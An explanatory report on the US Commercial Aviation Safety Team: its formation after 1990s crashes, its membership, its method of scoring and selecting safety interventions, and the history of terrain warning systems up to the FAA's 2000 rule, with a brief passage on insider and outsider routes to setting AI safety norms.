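# The Commercial Aviation Safety Team and joint government-industry safety work, with its lessons for AI

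## Why regulators, airlines, manufacturers and unions formed a joint team

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) is a voluntary American body in which regulators, airlines, aircraft manufacturers and unions agree on measures to prevent fatal airline accidents. It formed in 1997 and 1998, after a run of crashes shook public trust in flying and two national commissions called for a sharp cut in the accident rate. The team cannot order anyone to act, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the national regulator, keeps all its legal powers. In *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018), the FAA attributed an 83 percent fall in the fatality risk of US commercial aviation between 1998 and 2008 to the team's work together with new aircraft, new rules and other activities.

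### Who could do what in the mid-1990s

The FAA writes and enforces the safety rules and also runs air traffic control, so it is both the industry's regulator and one of the operators whose mistakes can cause a crash. Everyone who designs, builds, flies or repairs an airliner works to detailed FAA standards, and the agency can stop a single flight or ground a whole fleet. Those standards are minimums, and airlines and manufacturers usually exceeded them. The National Civil Aviation Review Commission, a panel that Congress created in 1996, described this arrangement in a safety report that Flight Safety Digest reprinted in *A Safe Flight into the Next Millennium* (1998).

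The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents, knows a great deal about why aircraft crash, but it can only recommend remedies, which the FAA may decline. It relies mainly on publicity to get them adopted. In May 1998, for example, it issued a new "Most Wanted" list of the ten improvements it thought most urgent across all forms of transport (NTSB, 1998). The effect of a recommendation depends on who receives it. The General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, wrote in *Aviation Safety* (2000) that its earlier work had found the FAA inconsistent in following through on important safety recommendations.

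Airlines and manufacturers control most of what happens on board. Bozin, the safety director of the Air Transport Association, the large airlines' trade body, writes in *Commercial Aviation Safety Team* that manufacturers are responsible for designing the aircraft and recommending how to fly and maintain it, while airlines are responsible for training, procedures and the maintenance programme. Most remedies therefore need action from more than one organisation. A manufacturer can design a better warning device, but it is useless until the FAA approves it, airlines buy it and crews learn how to respond to it.

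The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) represented crews at many airlines, the Allied Pilots Association represented pilots at American Airlines, and the National Air Traffic Controllers Association represented the FAA's own controllers. Pilots could strike, but the president had legal powers to intervene, and President Clinton used them to stop a strike by American's pilots a few minutes after it began in February 1997. For safety, the members' knowledge mattered more than the power to strike. Pilots and controllers see the near misses that leave no wreckage for the NTSB to examine, and they will keep quiet about them if reporting them could get them fired. A union can therefore determine whether a reporting scheme succeeds. American Airlines, its pilots' union and the FAA already ran one together, in which pilots disclosed safety problems anonymously, according to an FAA glossary for journalists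 (FAA 1998).

### Which flights count, and how airliners crash

CAST's goal covers Part 121, the section of the US aviation rules for scheduled airlines. Bozin defines its scope as operators of aircraft with ten or more passenger seats or 7,500 pounds of payload capacity. Commuter airlines with aircraft of 10 to 30 seats operated under a less stringent section, Part 135, until a December 1995 rule required them to meet the major airlines' standards. According to the FAA's chronology, 33 of the 39 affected airlines complied by March 1997. The smallest commuter planes, air taxis and private aircraft stayed outside Part 121. Counts of "airline accidents" from these years differ partly because only some authors include the commuters.

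In 1998 the FAA picked out six safety problems in airline flying. The definitions below follow GAO.

| Kind of accident | What happens | The record around 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled flight into terrain | The crew fly a working aircraft into the ground or water, usually at night or in cloud | Leading cause of fatal airline accidents worldwide |
| Loss of control | The pilots fail to keep or regain control of the aircraft when they should have been able to | Leading cause among large US airlines |
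| Approach and landing | The aircraft crashes on its way down to the runway or while landing, when a safe landing might have been possible | The most hazardous phases of flight worldwide |
| Runway incursion | An aircraft, vehicle or person strays onto a runway that another aircraft is using | All four fatal cases worldwide in 1987–96 involved US operators at US airports |
| Uncontained engine failure | A fast-spinning part cracks and bursts out of the engine casing | Two US accidents, one with 2 deaths and one with 111 |
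| Weather | Ice, turbulence or other conditions upset the aircraft | Three of five fatal ice and snow accidents worldwide in 1987–96 involved US operators |

The kinds overlap, since an aircraft that hits a hill short of the runway belongs to both the first and the third. GAO counted 85 fatal accidents in US commercial aviation from 1988 to 1997, with 1,756 deaths. The first three kinds accounted for 58 of the accidents, including 24 that involved commuter planes with nine seats or fewer. Most of those 24 happened in Alaska, where pilots flew into mountains in worsening weather. The airline specialists passed the 24 commuter cases to a sister group for private flying and kept the other 34.

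### Thirteen major crashes in thirty months

Between July 1994 and January 1997, US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents, in which 841 people died and 90 were seriously injured. These figures come from an article in the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine, AeroSafety World (2007), by an FAA analyst who had long taken part in CAST. *Safer Skies Position Report* (Duke, 2003), published in the pilots' union magazine, gives 16 fatal accidents for fiscal years 1994 to 1996, but it covers a different period and includes commuter flights that later came under Part 121.

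The US airline crashes between 1994 and early 1997 had little in common in their causes. USAir Flight 427 crashed at Pittsburgh in 1994, probably after its Boeing 737 yawed or rolled without any command from the crew. In May 1996, a fire that investigators linked to oxygen generators brought down ValuJet Flight 592 in the Florida Everglades. TWA Flight 800 crashed off Long Island two months later. In January 1997, a Comair commuter plane stalled in snowy weather and crashed 18 miles short of Detroit, killing all 29 people aboard. GAO told Congress in *Aviation Safety and Security* (1997) that 380 people died in accidents involving large US airlines in 1996, the most in 11 years.

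Several crashes close together can be bad luck, and the airlines' long-term safety record was good. Large US airlines had 26 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959. Jets, whose engines were far more reliable than the piston engines they replaced, cut that rate to one or fewer during the 1960s. The rate then barely changed for three decades, which worried safety officials more than any single crash.

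The expected number of accidents is the accident rate multiplied by the traffic, so if the rate stays flat, accidents grow in proportion to flights. GAO started from the average of six fatal commercial accidents a year in 1994–96, applied the FAA's growth forecasts and projected nine a year by 2007. The congressional panel counted only catastrophic accidents, those that destroy the aircraft, and expected the US total to rise from three or four a year to six or seven by 2010. It also projected that the world would lose a large jet every seven to ten days.

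None of this meant that any one passenger ran a greater risk, but people hear about crashes and not about the flights that land. The National Civil Aviation Review Commission, in *Avoiding Aviation Gridlock and Reducing the Accident Rate* (1997), put the chance of dying at about one in two million flights and still predicted that public confidence would slowly erode.

### Why the older methods had stalled

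The commissioners saw no new technology that could improve safety as much as the jet engine had. Bozin added that a large share of the airliners due to be flying in 2007 already existed, so a remedy that worked only on new designs would come too late to help much. The White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security pointed out in its *Final Report to President Clinton* (1997) that officials who must weigh benefits against costs find it hard to justify an expensive safety rule when accidents are rare.

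The White House commissioners cited two recent cases as proof that cooperation could move faster. In both, companies started early, but the FAA soon moved to require the work. In December 1996 most of the big airlines volunteered to fit smoke detectors in cargo holds, which ended a deadlock that had lasted most of a decade. When their trade association promised fire suppression as well, in May 1997, it planned to take five years, and the FAA reportedly proposed to require the work within three. In the other case, Boeing planned to modify the rudders of hundreds of 737s without waiting for a government order. On the day Boeing announced the plan, Vice President Al Gore said the FAA would require airlines to fit the new parts, and the agency published proposed orders two months later.

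Government and industry bodies made over a thousand safety recommendations during the 1990s, according to GAO. A single FAA conference in January 1995 drew more than 1,000 officials from government, companies and unions, who agreed on a goal of zero accidents and 173 high-priority initiatives. Much of the other work went on in parallel. The FAA studied controlled flight into terrain by itself, while the Flight Safety Foundation, an independent non-profit, ran its own project on the subject with little FAA involvement at first. Officials told GAO that such efforts generally failed when one group did not coordinate with others that had important roles in safety. An industry coalition said in a statement reported by FlightGlobal that past initiatives had been "all over the map, and often of marginal value".

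### Two commissions and one target

President Clinton announced the White House commission eight days after the loss of TWA Flight 800 and made Gore its chair. He asked it to deal first with security and the detection of explosives. The commission delivered its final report, with 57 recommendations, in February 1997, three months before the director of the FBI announced that the evidence pointed to mechanical failure. The recommendation that had the most influence on later safety work was a national goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by a factor of five, or 80 percent, within ten years. Experts at the FAA and at NASA, which also does aviation research, had said they were confident this was possible with the right resources.

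The commissioners wanted government and industry to work toward the goal as partners. Government would set the goal and then work with industry on the best way to reach it. It would keep all its authority and fully enforce the law where a company was unwilling to be a partner. The commissioners also wanted inspectors to concentrate on the riskiest operators, and they wanted legal protection for safety data that companies volunteer and for employees who report violations.

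The congressional panel, led by former congressman Norman Mineta, reported in December 1997 and backed the same 80 percent target. Its 21 members doubted that relying mainly on enforcement would bring broad improvement. They asked the FAA and industry to rank the hundreds of outstanding recommendations by objective analysis of data, put the best into one strategic plan and measure progress against it. They thought a few well-chosen actions would save more lives than trying to do a little of everything. They wanted priorities set by consensus as far as possible, with the FAA deciding where consensus failed.

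### From an industry group to CAST

In January 1997, before either report came out, the Air Transport Association, Boeing and the pilots' union ALPA founded the Industry Safety Strategy Team. The founders accepted that the FAA mattered but chose to begin with the private sector. Airbus, McDonnell Douglas, the engine makers General Electric and Pratt & Whitney, and the manufacturers' trade association soon joined. The group spent its first year studying fatal accidents and their causes, and published a Commercial Aviation Safety Agenda in December 1997. Early in 1998 it renamed itself the Commercial Aviation Safety Strategy Team, or CASST, and began talks with the FAA on merging their efforts.

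On 14 April 1998 Gore, Transportation Secretary Rodney Slater and FAA Administrator Jane Garvey announced the FAA's own programme, Safer Skies, which directed the agency's resources to the leading causes of accidents in three areas: airlines, private flying and cabin safety. Its airline and cabin items closely matched the industry's agenda, and Bozin says this was no coincidence. GAO's analysis found that the six airline items accounted for 79 percent of fatal commercial accidents in 1988–97, which counts against the suspicion that the regulator simply adopted the industry's list, at least in its choice of problems.

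In mid-1998 industry and government dropped the idea of cooperating as separate parties and created a single body, CAST, which took on the airline part of Safer Skies. That autumn it wrote a charter, elected one co-chair from each side and adopted the goal of an 80 percent cut in the fatal accident rate of Part 121 airlines by 2007. The FAA, NASA, the Defense Department and Europe's joint aviation authorities held the government seats. The Allied Pilots Association joined ALPA on the industry side. The controllers' union began as an observer, and by 2007 AeroSafety World listed it as a full member. Neither that list nor Bozin's includes the NTSB or any passenger organisation.

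This history explains why sources disagree about when the team began. The FAA and AeroSafety World give 1997, when the industry group started. A date of early 1998 fits when the group changed its name to CASST and first held talks with the FAA. Bozin, who wrote closest to the events, reserves the name CAST for the joint body of mid-1998.

### Building the technology or pressing from outside

CAST brought aircraft manufacturers together with people who build no aircraft, which makes it relevant to those who want advanced AI to be safe. Some of them argue that only the builders of frontier systems, the most capable AI models of the day, can shape the safety norms for such systems. They say builders meet new hazards first because they have the models. Builders can also test a safeguard on a real product and show that it works at a bearable cost, which gives competitors and lawmakers a standard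 to copy. They add that officials seek builders' advice because builders know the technology, and that anyone who stays out gives up this influence while less careful people build the systems anyway. On this view, people face an insider-outsider choice between building the technology and helping to write its norms, or pressing for norms from outside with less influence.

Others argue that people can influence an industry without building its products. In their view, legislators, courts, accident investigators, unions, independent researchers and journalists can all change what an industry treats as acceptable, and can demand things that would cost a producer money. They also say that a company that has to keep up with its competitors increases the pressure for speed and has reason to favour norms it already meets. They conclude that outsiders need access to the evidence and some power to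 act on it, and that people who care about safety would do better to work for those than to add another competitor.

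## How the team chooses safety measures

People who don't build aircraft can influence CAST's choices only by taking part in them. CAST makes some of them full members, lets others observe, and leaves out the rest. It then uses a scoring method to narrow hundreds of possible safety measures to a few that every member will support.

### Members, observers and absentees

AeroSafety World listed 16 full members and eight observers in 2007.

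| Group | Full members | Observers |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | FAA, NASA, Defense Department, Transport Canada, Europe's aviation authorities | Australia's aviation authority; ICAO, the UN agency for civil aviation |
| Manufacturers | Boeing, Airbus, an engine makers' representative, the Aerospace Industries Association | None |
| Airlines | Air Transport Association, Regional Airline Association | National Air Carrier Association, a business aviation group, and the international, Canadian and Asia-Pacific airline associations |
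| Workers | Two US pilots' unions, the international pilots' federation, the controllers' union | Association of Flight Attendants |
| Independent | Flight Safety Foundation | None |

Slides that CAST prepared around 2008 give a somewhat different membership list. They show the controllers' union and the NTSB as observers and the National Air Carrier Association as a full member.

Most full members are organisations that would have to carry out a remedy or work with it every day, so the omission of flight attendants is odd. CAST devoted a study to turbulence, which had killed only four people in 50 years but caused the largest share of serious injuries, and cabin crew were especially exposed to it. Neither list includes passengers, victims' families or a mechanics' union, although CAST has adopted measures on maintenance.

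### How the members decide

The executive committee has co-chairs from government and industry, and each member organisation sends a senior official who can commit that organisation to specific actions. The official may need to consult colleagues first, but once the members agree, they expect one another to act.

Discussions are confidential. Representatives may raise any issue and speak frankly, and nobody may share sensitive data without the owner's consent. This makes it easier for a company to admit a problem, but it also prevents outsiders from learning which member argued against which remedy. They can still see some of the results. CAST's *Approach and Landing Accident Reduction (ALAR) Joint Safety Implementation Team (JSIT)* (2001) includes the scores of the remedies that the team considered, and the team asked CAST to treat the report as a public document.

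CAST works by consensus. In 2001, final approval of a project meant that the members' organisations had reviewed the plan, commented on it and agreed to it. In principle, then, a member that would have to pay for a remedy can hold out for a cheaper version.

CAST cannot order anyone to act, so only the FAA can make a measure binding, by writing a rule through its ordinary procedure. The FAA can also apply softer pressure, which the 2001 plan for pilot training relied on. The airlines' trade association would produce a training guide by June 2001, and in August the FAA would issue a bulletin strongly recommending that airlines cover the guide's topics. In October the FAA would find out which airlines were not covering them, and it would check again in August 2002.

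Even full agreement within CAST does not cover every airline. CAST's *Runway Excursion Joint Safety Analysis and Implementation Team* (2015) estimated that airlines belonging to CAST's three member associations carried out 93 percent of US airline operations.

### From accident reports to possible remedies

CAST's members first had to agree on which accidents to study. They listed fatal accidents and hull losses, in which the aircraft is written off, from 1987 to 1996. The list covered Part 121 passenger and cargo flights and the commuter flights that were then moving to Part 121. CAST assigned each accident to a single type. It has since updated the list and built a similar one for other countries.

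For each type of accident, CAST set up a joint safety analysis team (JSAT). Its slides give a typical size of 45 to 50 specialists. The first of these teams started in autumn 1997 on controlled flight into terrain. It chose ten well-documented accident reports from several countries and took each one through the same steps:

1. The team wrote out the chain of events that led to the crash.
2. It looked for problems along the chain, meaning things that somebody did wrong or failed to do. Some of these did not appear explicitly in the official report.
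3. It proposed possible remedies, which CAST calls interventions, for each problem.
4. It estimated how effective each intervention would be against accidents of that type.

Suppose a crew descended below the safe altitude because neither pilot was watching the altimeter. One intervention would be a device that calls out the altitude automatically, and another would be training pilots to monitor each other.

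The team delivered 106 interventions in November 1998. Because nobody had used the method before, CAST had the team review studies of the same problem by ICAO, the Flight Safety Foundation and a Dutch research laboratory. This review was a useful check, but the effectiveness scores were still the judgement of experts who had studied ten crashes.

### From remedies to an agreed plan

A joint implementation team (JSIT) then assessed what on the list was practical. CAST used the same team for terrain and landing accidents. Twelve of the team's 22 listed members worked for the FAA and four represented pilots' unions. The other six came from airlines, their trade association, Boeing, Airbus and ICAO.

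An implementation team considers six aspects of feasibility:

- **Technical:** can anyone actually do it?
- **Financial:** can the organisations involved pay for it?
- **Operational:** will it fit into the aviation system and produce results?
- **Schedule:** can they finish it within the stated time?
- **Regulatory:** can they do it without a lengthy regulatory process?
- **Sociological:** will the public accept it?

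In the 2001 landing study, small groups of specialists scored each intervention on the six aspects and averaged the results into a feasibility score from 1 to 3. The whole team then reviewed the scores and changed some of them to reach consensus. Next, the team multiplied each feasibility score by the analysis team's effectiveness score, which ran from 0 to 6. A proposal to put the critical items first on cockpit checklists ranked highest, with 5 for effectiveness and 2.8 for feasibility. Its product was 14.2 rather than 14 because the team multiplied before rounding.

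The team set the cutoff at 5.1 only after it had sorted the interventions by score. It had already put all 192 into 20 groups by subject, and it kept the 13 groups with at least one intervention at or above the cutoff. Earlier terrain projects or other programmes already dealt with the main items in six of these. The team divided a seventh, on standard procedures, among other projects and recommended more research on an eighth, on equipment that detects failures before they happen. The remaining five became projects on aircraft design, pilot training, cockpit equipment, maintenance and safety culture.

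CAST reviewed this work at several points. Before giving final approval, the members took the detailed plans back to their own organisations and confirmed that the money and staff were available. Each plan named an organisation to coordinate the project and others to deliver each part by a set date. CAST now calls an adopted measure a safety enhancement.

Other studies narrowed their lists in much the same way. The figures below come from AeroSafety World, except those for runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the end or side of a runway.

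| Study | Possible remedies | What CAST adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled flight into terrain | 106 | 8 projects |
| Approach and landing | 192 | 5 projects |
| Loss of control | 292 | 11 projects in three areas |
| Turbulence | 30 | 4 projects |
| Runway incursion | 22 | 7 projects |
| Runway excursion | 274 | 7 measures and a research plan |

The counts are somewhat uncertain. CAST's *SE013 DIP*, the detailed plan for training air traffic controllers, refers to nine project areas from the terrain study, perhaps because that number includes a research project. The slides from about 2008 give a running total of more than 900 interventions and 70 adopted measures. A later index of the CAST plan has 127 entries.

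Eleven organisations had already published 15 reports on runway excursions, so CAST saw no need to reconstruct the chain of events in each accident again. Its runway excursion team instead collected the 274 recommendations in those reports, merged them into 75 strategies and then 16 broader concepts, and scored these against ten US accidents from 2002 to 2011.

### Weighing accidents by severity

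CAST expected projects from different studies to compete for the same money, so it created a permanent measurement team (JIMDAT) to rank them. The team scores the severity of every accident in the data set, then estimates how much each project would reduce the risk of each accident. It later tracks how much of each project the members have carried out.

The runway excursion study measured an accident's severity as the share of people on board who died, so an accident that killed 20 of 100 people would count as 0.2. The worldwide average for runway excursions was 0.29.

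Two measures often overlap, because either might have prevented the same crash. If the team added their effects, it would count some of the benefit twice. AeroSafety World describes the scoring only in outline and gives no formula for combining overlapping measures. The following example is invented, and it assumes that the two measures work independently, so that each removes its share of whatever risk the other leaves.

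Accident A killed everyone on board and has a severity of 1.0. Accident B killed a fifth of those on board and has a severity of 0.2. The total risk is therefore 1.2. A warning device would have had a 60 percent chance of preventing A but could not have prevented B. A training course would have had a 30 percent chance of preventing A and a 50 percent chance of preventing B.

| Measure | Chance of preventing A | Chance of preventing B | Share of total risk removed |
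|---|---|---|---|
| Device alone | 60% | 0% | 0.60 ÷ 1.2 = 50% |
| Training alone | 30% | 50% | (0.30 + 0.10) ÷ 1.2 = 33% |
| Both | 72% | 50% | (0.72 + 0.10) ÷ 1.2 = 68% |

The device leaves 40 percent of the risk of accident A, and the training leaves 70 percent of that, or 28 percent, so together they remove 72 percent. Simple addition would have given a combined effect of 83 percent instead of 68 percent.

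The device ranks first in the table because it addresses the more severe accident. If the team counted each accident equally, training would rank first, since it would prevent 0.8 accidents on average and the device only 0.6. The total reduction in risk also depends on uptake, and if airlines fitted the device to half their aircraft, the two measures together would remove 51 percent of the risk.

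How overlaps are treated also makes a large difference with real estimates. The runway excursion team expected six of its measures to reduce the risk of runway excursions by 15, 14, 7.4, 23.3, 9.2 and 4 percent. These add up to 73 percent, but if the measures work independently, the combined reduction is about 55 percent.

### The cost test

CAST also requires what it calls a good "return on safety". AeroSafety World reported in 2007 that the plan would cost government and industry about $540 million over 13 years and reduce risk by an estimated 73 percent. Adopting everything the implementation teams had proposed would have cost far more and added little further safety.

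The measurement team compared this with the cost of accidents, which it put at an average of $90 per Part 121 flight, or about $1.05 billion a year. It estimated that the plan would reduce the average to $32, saving more than $670 million a year. The plan would therefore pay for itself in less than a year once it was fully in place. These savings are estimates of what the measures should achieve, not results measured from the accident record.

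The runway excursion study shows how the team calculates such a figure. The team predicted that US airlines would have 1.1 fatal hull losses and 9.7 non-fatal ones between 2014 and 2025 if nothing more was done. With 108 people on an average flight and a severity of 0.29, a fatal accident would kill 31. The Transportation Department valued each life saved at $9.1 million in such analyses, so the team put the loss of life at $285 million. It added $25 million per accident for the aircraft, the investigation and the clean-up. Preventing all the predicted accidents would be worth $584 million, or $5.8 million for each percentage point of risk removed.

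The agreed measures would cost about $20 million, and the five whose costs and benefits the team compared directly would return at least seven times their cost. However, the $20 million excludes two large items: federal money already committed by law to safer runway ends, and the cost of equipping whole fleets with devices that warn pilots when they are about to overrun the runway.

### Tracking progress and finding new problems

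GAO audited the process in 2000, when only a few teams had finished. It judged the method of choosing measures reasonable and found that government and industry had used it to reach consensus. But it found that the tracking system for airline measures lacked the detail needed to tell whether members were keeping their commitments. Five teams in the wider Safer Skies programme had begun to put measures into effect, but only the one on engine failures had a way to assess whether they worked.

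GAO also asked what would happen if money ran short and someone proposed a better safety measure later. The team on loss of control, the leading cause, had only just started work, and nobody had a procedure for moving funds from earlier projects. FAA officials agreed that they needed better tracking, though in less detail than GAO wanted, but disagreed that they needed criteria for moving money. By 2001 the landing plans included lead organisations and milestones, which addressed part of the criticism.

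A method that starts from past crashes is slow to reveal new hazards, and it has less data to draw on as crashes become rarer. The runway incursion team therefore studied incidents as well as accidents, and CAST later asked the measurement team to use incident data to find risks before they led to deaths.

CAST now belongs to the U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST), which also includes the teams for private flying, helicopters and drones. USAST's *Welcome to the U.S. Aviation Safety Team* describes a single governing structure, linked to a programme that pools confidential flight data. Possible hazards go into a national registry. Analysts make a first assessment, which USAST uses to set priorities and agree on the next step. An issue can qualify because existing procedures look inadequate or because a coming change might weaken them. USAST also accepts issues that may become "highly visible",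 so public attention can now put an issue on the list without support from the data. According to VAI (2026), the combined team met at the headquarters of the vertical flight trade body in July 2026.

### What the filters screen out

The published scores from 2001 suggest that favouring remedies without a "lengthy regulatory process" did little directly to keep out new rules. Regulation was one of six aspects, so a remedy with the lowest mark for regulation and full marks for the rest would still average 2.67 out of 3. Terrain warning systems scored 10.8, twice the cutoff, although they depended on a federal rule. The implementation team for controlled flight into terrain, the CFIT JSIT, planned to track their progress first by the issue of the final rule and then by the percentage of the fleet that complied.

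CAST could also select measures that would take years to introduce. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that a later team on loss of control had drawn up a "short list" of voluntary measures, some of which relied on technology that might not be in wide use until 2035.

Proposed rules on pilots' rest scored badly, for more than one reason. One proposal was for regulators to consider realistic rest conditions when setting the requirements. It scored 2.1 for effectiveness but only 1.8 for feasibility, and the product, 3.9, was too low to pass. Sixteen other remedies, mostly concerning training, procedures or manuals, had the same effectiveness score but passed because the team thought they were easier to carry out. The rest proposal therefore failed because of its feasibility score, but that score is published only as an average of six aspects, so we can't tell which of them lowered it. A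 broader proposal to update the limits on flying and duty time scored only 1.1 for effectiveness and would have failed even with a perfect feasibility score.

Remedies for commercial pressure and weak oversight often received low effectiveness scores. Adequately funding and training regulators scored 1.3, ending the official tracking of on-time arrivals scored 0.6, and guaranteeing that airlines' reward systems would not penalise crews for abandoning a landing scored 0.5. The analysis team rated each remedy by what it would have done in a particular set of crashes. The low scores may be accurate, but this method favours remedies that act on the immediate causes of a crash. An overstretched regulator may add a little to the risk of every flight without being the clear cause of any one accident.

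The method was even harder to apply to remedies meant to discover hazards. The analysis team gave no effectiveness score to shared safety data or no-blame reporting. The terrain study still led CAST to adopt programmes to analyse flight data, so a missing score did not always rule out a good idea.

Some interventions passed the scoring but were weakened in the final plan. Under one, regulators would have required electronic checklists, or a mechanical or procedural substitute where airlines could not install them. It scored 7.0, well above the cutoff. In the final plan, the FAA would instead write guidance on electronic checklists for new aircraft designs, and airlines and manufacturers would review the checklists on older aircraft. Under another intervention, airlines would have fitted automatic altitude call-outs to their existing fleets, or a simpler reminder if they could not. The plan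 provided call-outs for new designs and gave older aircraft the simpler reminder, a marker on the altimeter. The need for consensus seems to have affected the interventions more at this stage than the regulatory test had affected their scores.

The runway excursion study ended similarly. Overrun warnings had the largest estimated effect of any measure meant to prevent these accidents, at 23.3 percent if every US airline fitted them to its whole fleet by 2025. Airbus, Boeing and Honeywell were all developing such systems and supported the study team, so the manufacturers had no reason to object. CAST asked them to continue and asked each airline to study whether the equipment was worth buying. The team thought full adoption was unlikely because the equipment would not pay for itself on aircraft close to retirement. On landing calculations, CAST coordinated its work with an FAA effort to adopt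 as many of an advisory committee's recommendations as possible "without requiring rulemaking". A USAST web page, apparently a draft, includes "non-regulatory safety enhancements" among the things its teams propose.

The argument for this approach is that a remedy saves lives only if someone carries it out, and many of the recommendations of the 1990s had led to little. By October 2007, CAST's members had completed 40 of their 65 projects and were working on the other 25. A low score did not necessarily mean that a remedy was abandoned. CAST noted in 2001 that other organisations were already dealing with most of the remedies it had not selected, and the FAA could still write rules on any of them.

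That record is good, but a count of completed projects gives a new cockpit device the same weight as a reminder about existing guidance. Three of the four parts of the 2001 maintenance project consisted of FAA guidance with completion dates between March 1997 and April 1998, before the landing study had begun. The team considered the existing maintenance rules adequate and wanted airlines and inspectors to follow them more strictly. It also wrote that the FAA would have to start making new rules if they did not.

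## Who set the norm for terrain warnings in the cockpit

CAST's list of safety enhancements begins with a device that warns pilots of high ground ahead. *SE001* (2022), an entry in the online safety reference SKYbrary, marks it as completed. But well before government and industry merged their efforts in CAST, a manufacturer had invented the device and the NTSB had urged the FAA to require it if it worked.

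### The first device and its blind spots

Don Bateman, an engineer at the avionics company United Control, led the work on the first ground proximity warning systems (GPWS) around 1970. The business later belonged to Sundstrand, AlliedSignal and finally Honeywell, so several company names appear in accounts of the device.

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its way to Dulles airport and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The FAA's rule requiring GPWS on large airliners is dated 18 December, 17 days later. *Terrain Awareness and Warning System* (1998), the FAA's proposal for a later rule, does not mention the crash and attributes the 1974 rule to studies from the early 1970s and to NTSB recommendations. An agency can rarely write a technical rule from scratch in 17 days, so the crash probably hurried a decision for which the evidence already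 existed.

The older device uses a radio altimeter, which measures the aircraft's height by bouncing a signal off the ground directly below. It sounds an alarm if, for example, the aircraft is sinking too fast or the ground is rising towards it. But it cannot detect terrain ahead. Suppose an aircraft flies level at 240 knots, 2,000 feet above a flat valley, towards a ridge that rises 3,000 feet in one nautical mile. The altimeter reads 2,000 feet until the aircraft reaches the foot of the slope. By then the aircraft is ten seconds from impact, but the pilot and aircraft together need about 12 to 15 seconds to respond to a warning.

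The device also had a blind spot near airports. On some approaches, pilots get guidance left and right but not up and down. To prevent false alarms on these approaches, the device became less sensitive once the crew lowered the wheels and flaps. A crew descending steadily towards a place with no runway could therefore get no warning.

### Fifteen years with the same standard

Manufacturers improved the device faster than the FAA raised its minimum standard. In 1978, a National Airlines crew approaching Pensacola, Florida, heard the "pull up" alarm and thought it meant only that they were descending too fast. The captain slowed the descent, but the aircraft still hit the water and three passengers drowned. A year later the NTSB asked the FAA to require alarms that named the danger, which at least one manufacturer already sold. The FAA replied in 1987 that its existing rules were adequate.

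In 1989, a charter flight with an early model of the device hit a ridge in the Azores, killing all 144 people on board. The alarm sounded six and a half seconds before impact, and the aircraft needed to climb only about 100 feet more to clear the ridge. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1992), a newer model that took airspeed into account could have sounded up to 28 seconds before impact. The FAA's standard had not changed for more than 15 years, and many airliners met only that minimum.

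The NTSB asked for a better standard and for airlines to replace the older equipment. It also foresaw a system that would compare an aircraft's position with a worldwide terrain database, though it thought storing so much data would be difficult. It knew Sundstrand was developing a simpler version, which would store airport positions and warn crews flying too low anywhere else. So the investigators had described the next device three and a half years before the Cali crash, but they knew what was feasible partly because Sundstrand was already developing it.

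In the history thesis *Divided by Design*, Woolard (2026) argues that separating the investigator from the regulator created a self-correcting system. The history of terrain warnings only partly supports this. The NTSB promptly found and published the fault, but the FAA took eight years to reject the first request and did not raise its standard until 1996.

### Adding a map

The newer device is called enhanced GPWS or, in FAA rules, a terrain awareness and warning system (TAWS). It stores a digital terrain map and gets the aircraft's position from satellites or the navigation computer. It compares the position and flight path with the map and sounds an alarm if the aircraft is heading for high ground. A cockpit screen also shows the surrounding terrain with the dangerous part highlighted.

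The first approved model gave one alert about 60 seconds before a possible impact and another at about 30 seconds, while the older device typically gave 20 seconds of warning or less. AlliedSignal, the manufacturer, chose the new times using data from real crashes. It could have made the alarm sound earlier, but pilots tend to ignore or disable an alarm that is often wrong. The manufacturer therefore made one of the most important technical judgements behind the later rule.

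The government supplied some of the terrain data. According to the White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security, Vice President Gore announced on 15 January 1997 that the Defense Department was releasing a version of its global terrain database for civilian use.

### The crash near Cali

On the night of 20 December 1995, American Airlines Flight 965 was descending towards Cali, Colombia, in clear weather. The captain set the navigation computer to fly directly to Cali, which removed the points along the way from the crew's display, including a radio beacon they were supposed to report passing. The pilots became unsure of their position, and the Boeing 757 turned east, away from its route, and then back to the right while still descending among mountains.

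The aircraft had the older warning device, which sounded only 12 seconds before the recording ended. The crew began to add power and raise the nose within two seconds but left the speedbrakes extended. These wing panels slow an aircraft and reduce its ability to climb. The aircraft hit trees at the top of a ridge, and 159 of the 163 people on board died.

The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1996) treated this as a failure of training and procedure as well as equipment. NTSB engineers calculated that if the crew had retracted the speedbrakes one second after starting to climb, the aircraft would have passed 150 feet above the point of impact and might have cleared the mountain. The NTSB made 17 recommendations, including mandatory simulator training in escaping from terrain. Recommendation A-96-101 asked the FAA to study the enhanced device and, if it was effective, to require it on all large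 transport aircraft.

Airlines were already trying the system. Fitzsimmons, an aviation journalist, reported early in 1996 that British Airways had fitted it to a Boeing 747 and that United planned to equip 20 Airbus A320s. American also planned trials, and the crash at Cali made the matter more urgent for the airline.

### From the crash to the rule

| Date | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
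| September 1996 | American Airlines | Ordered the enhanced device for its whole fleet |
| 16 October 1996 | NTSB | Asked the FAA to study it and require it if effective |
| February 1997 | White House commission | Urged its installation in all commercial and military passenger aircraft |
| By early 1998 | Air Transport Association | Pledged that its member airlines would install it |
| 26 August 1998 | FAA | Proposed a rule |
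| November 1998 | CAST's terrain analysis team | Delivered its list of possible remedies |
| 29 March 2000 | FAA | Issued the final rule |
| 29 March 2005 | Airlines and other operators | Had to have the device on all aircraft covered by the rule |

American's order came a month before the NTSB's letter. It was worth $20 million and covered 635 aircraft, which the airline planned to equip by mid-1999, according to FlightGlobal. American had just lost an aircraft and 159 people, so the purchase was not an ordinary voluntary one, but no regulator had required it.

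The trade association's pledge is harder to separate from the coming rule. Before the FAA published its proposal, Lopez reported that the airlines had agreed to install the system "anticipating the FAA's move". He put the cost of equipping airline and regional fleets at $600 million or more, and AlliedSignal was then the only manufacturer. Transportation Secretary Slater said the voluntary programme would start up to a year "sooner than if the government had acted alone", according to Aviation Week's *U.S. airlines get jump on ground proximity warning rule*. This was a forecast, and Slater had reason to praise the partnership, but even a year's gain would have protected many flights.

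### What the rule added to the pledge

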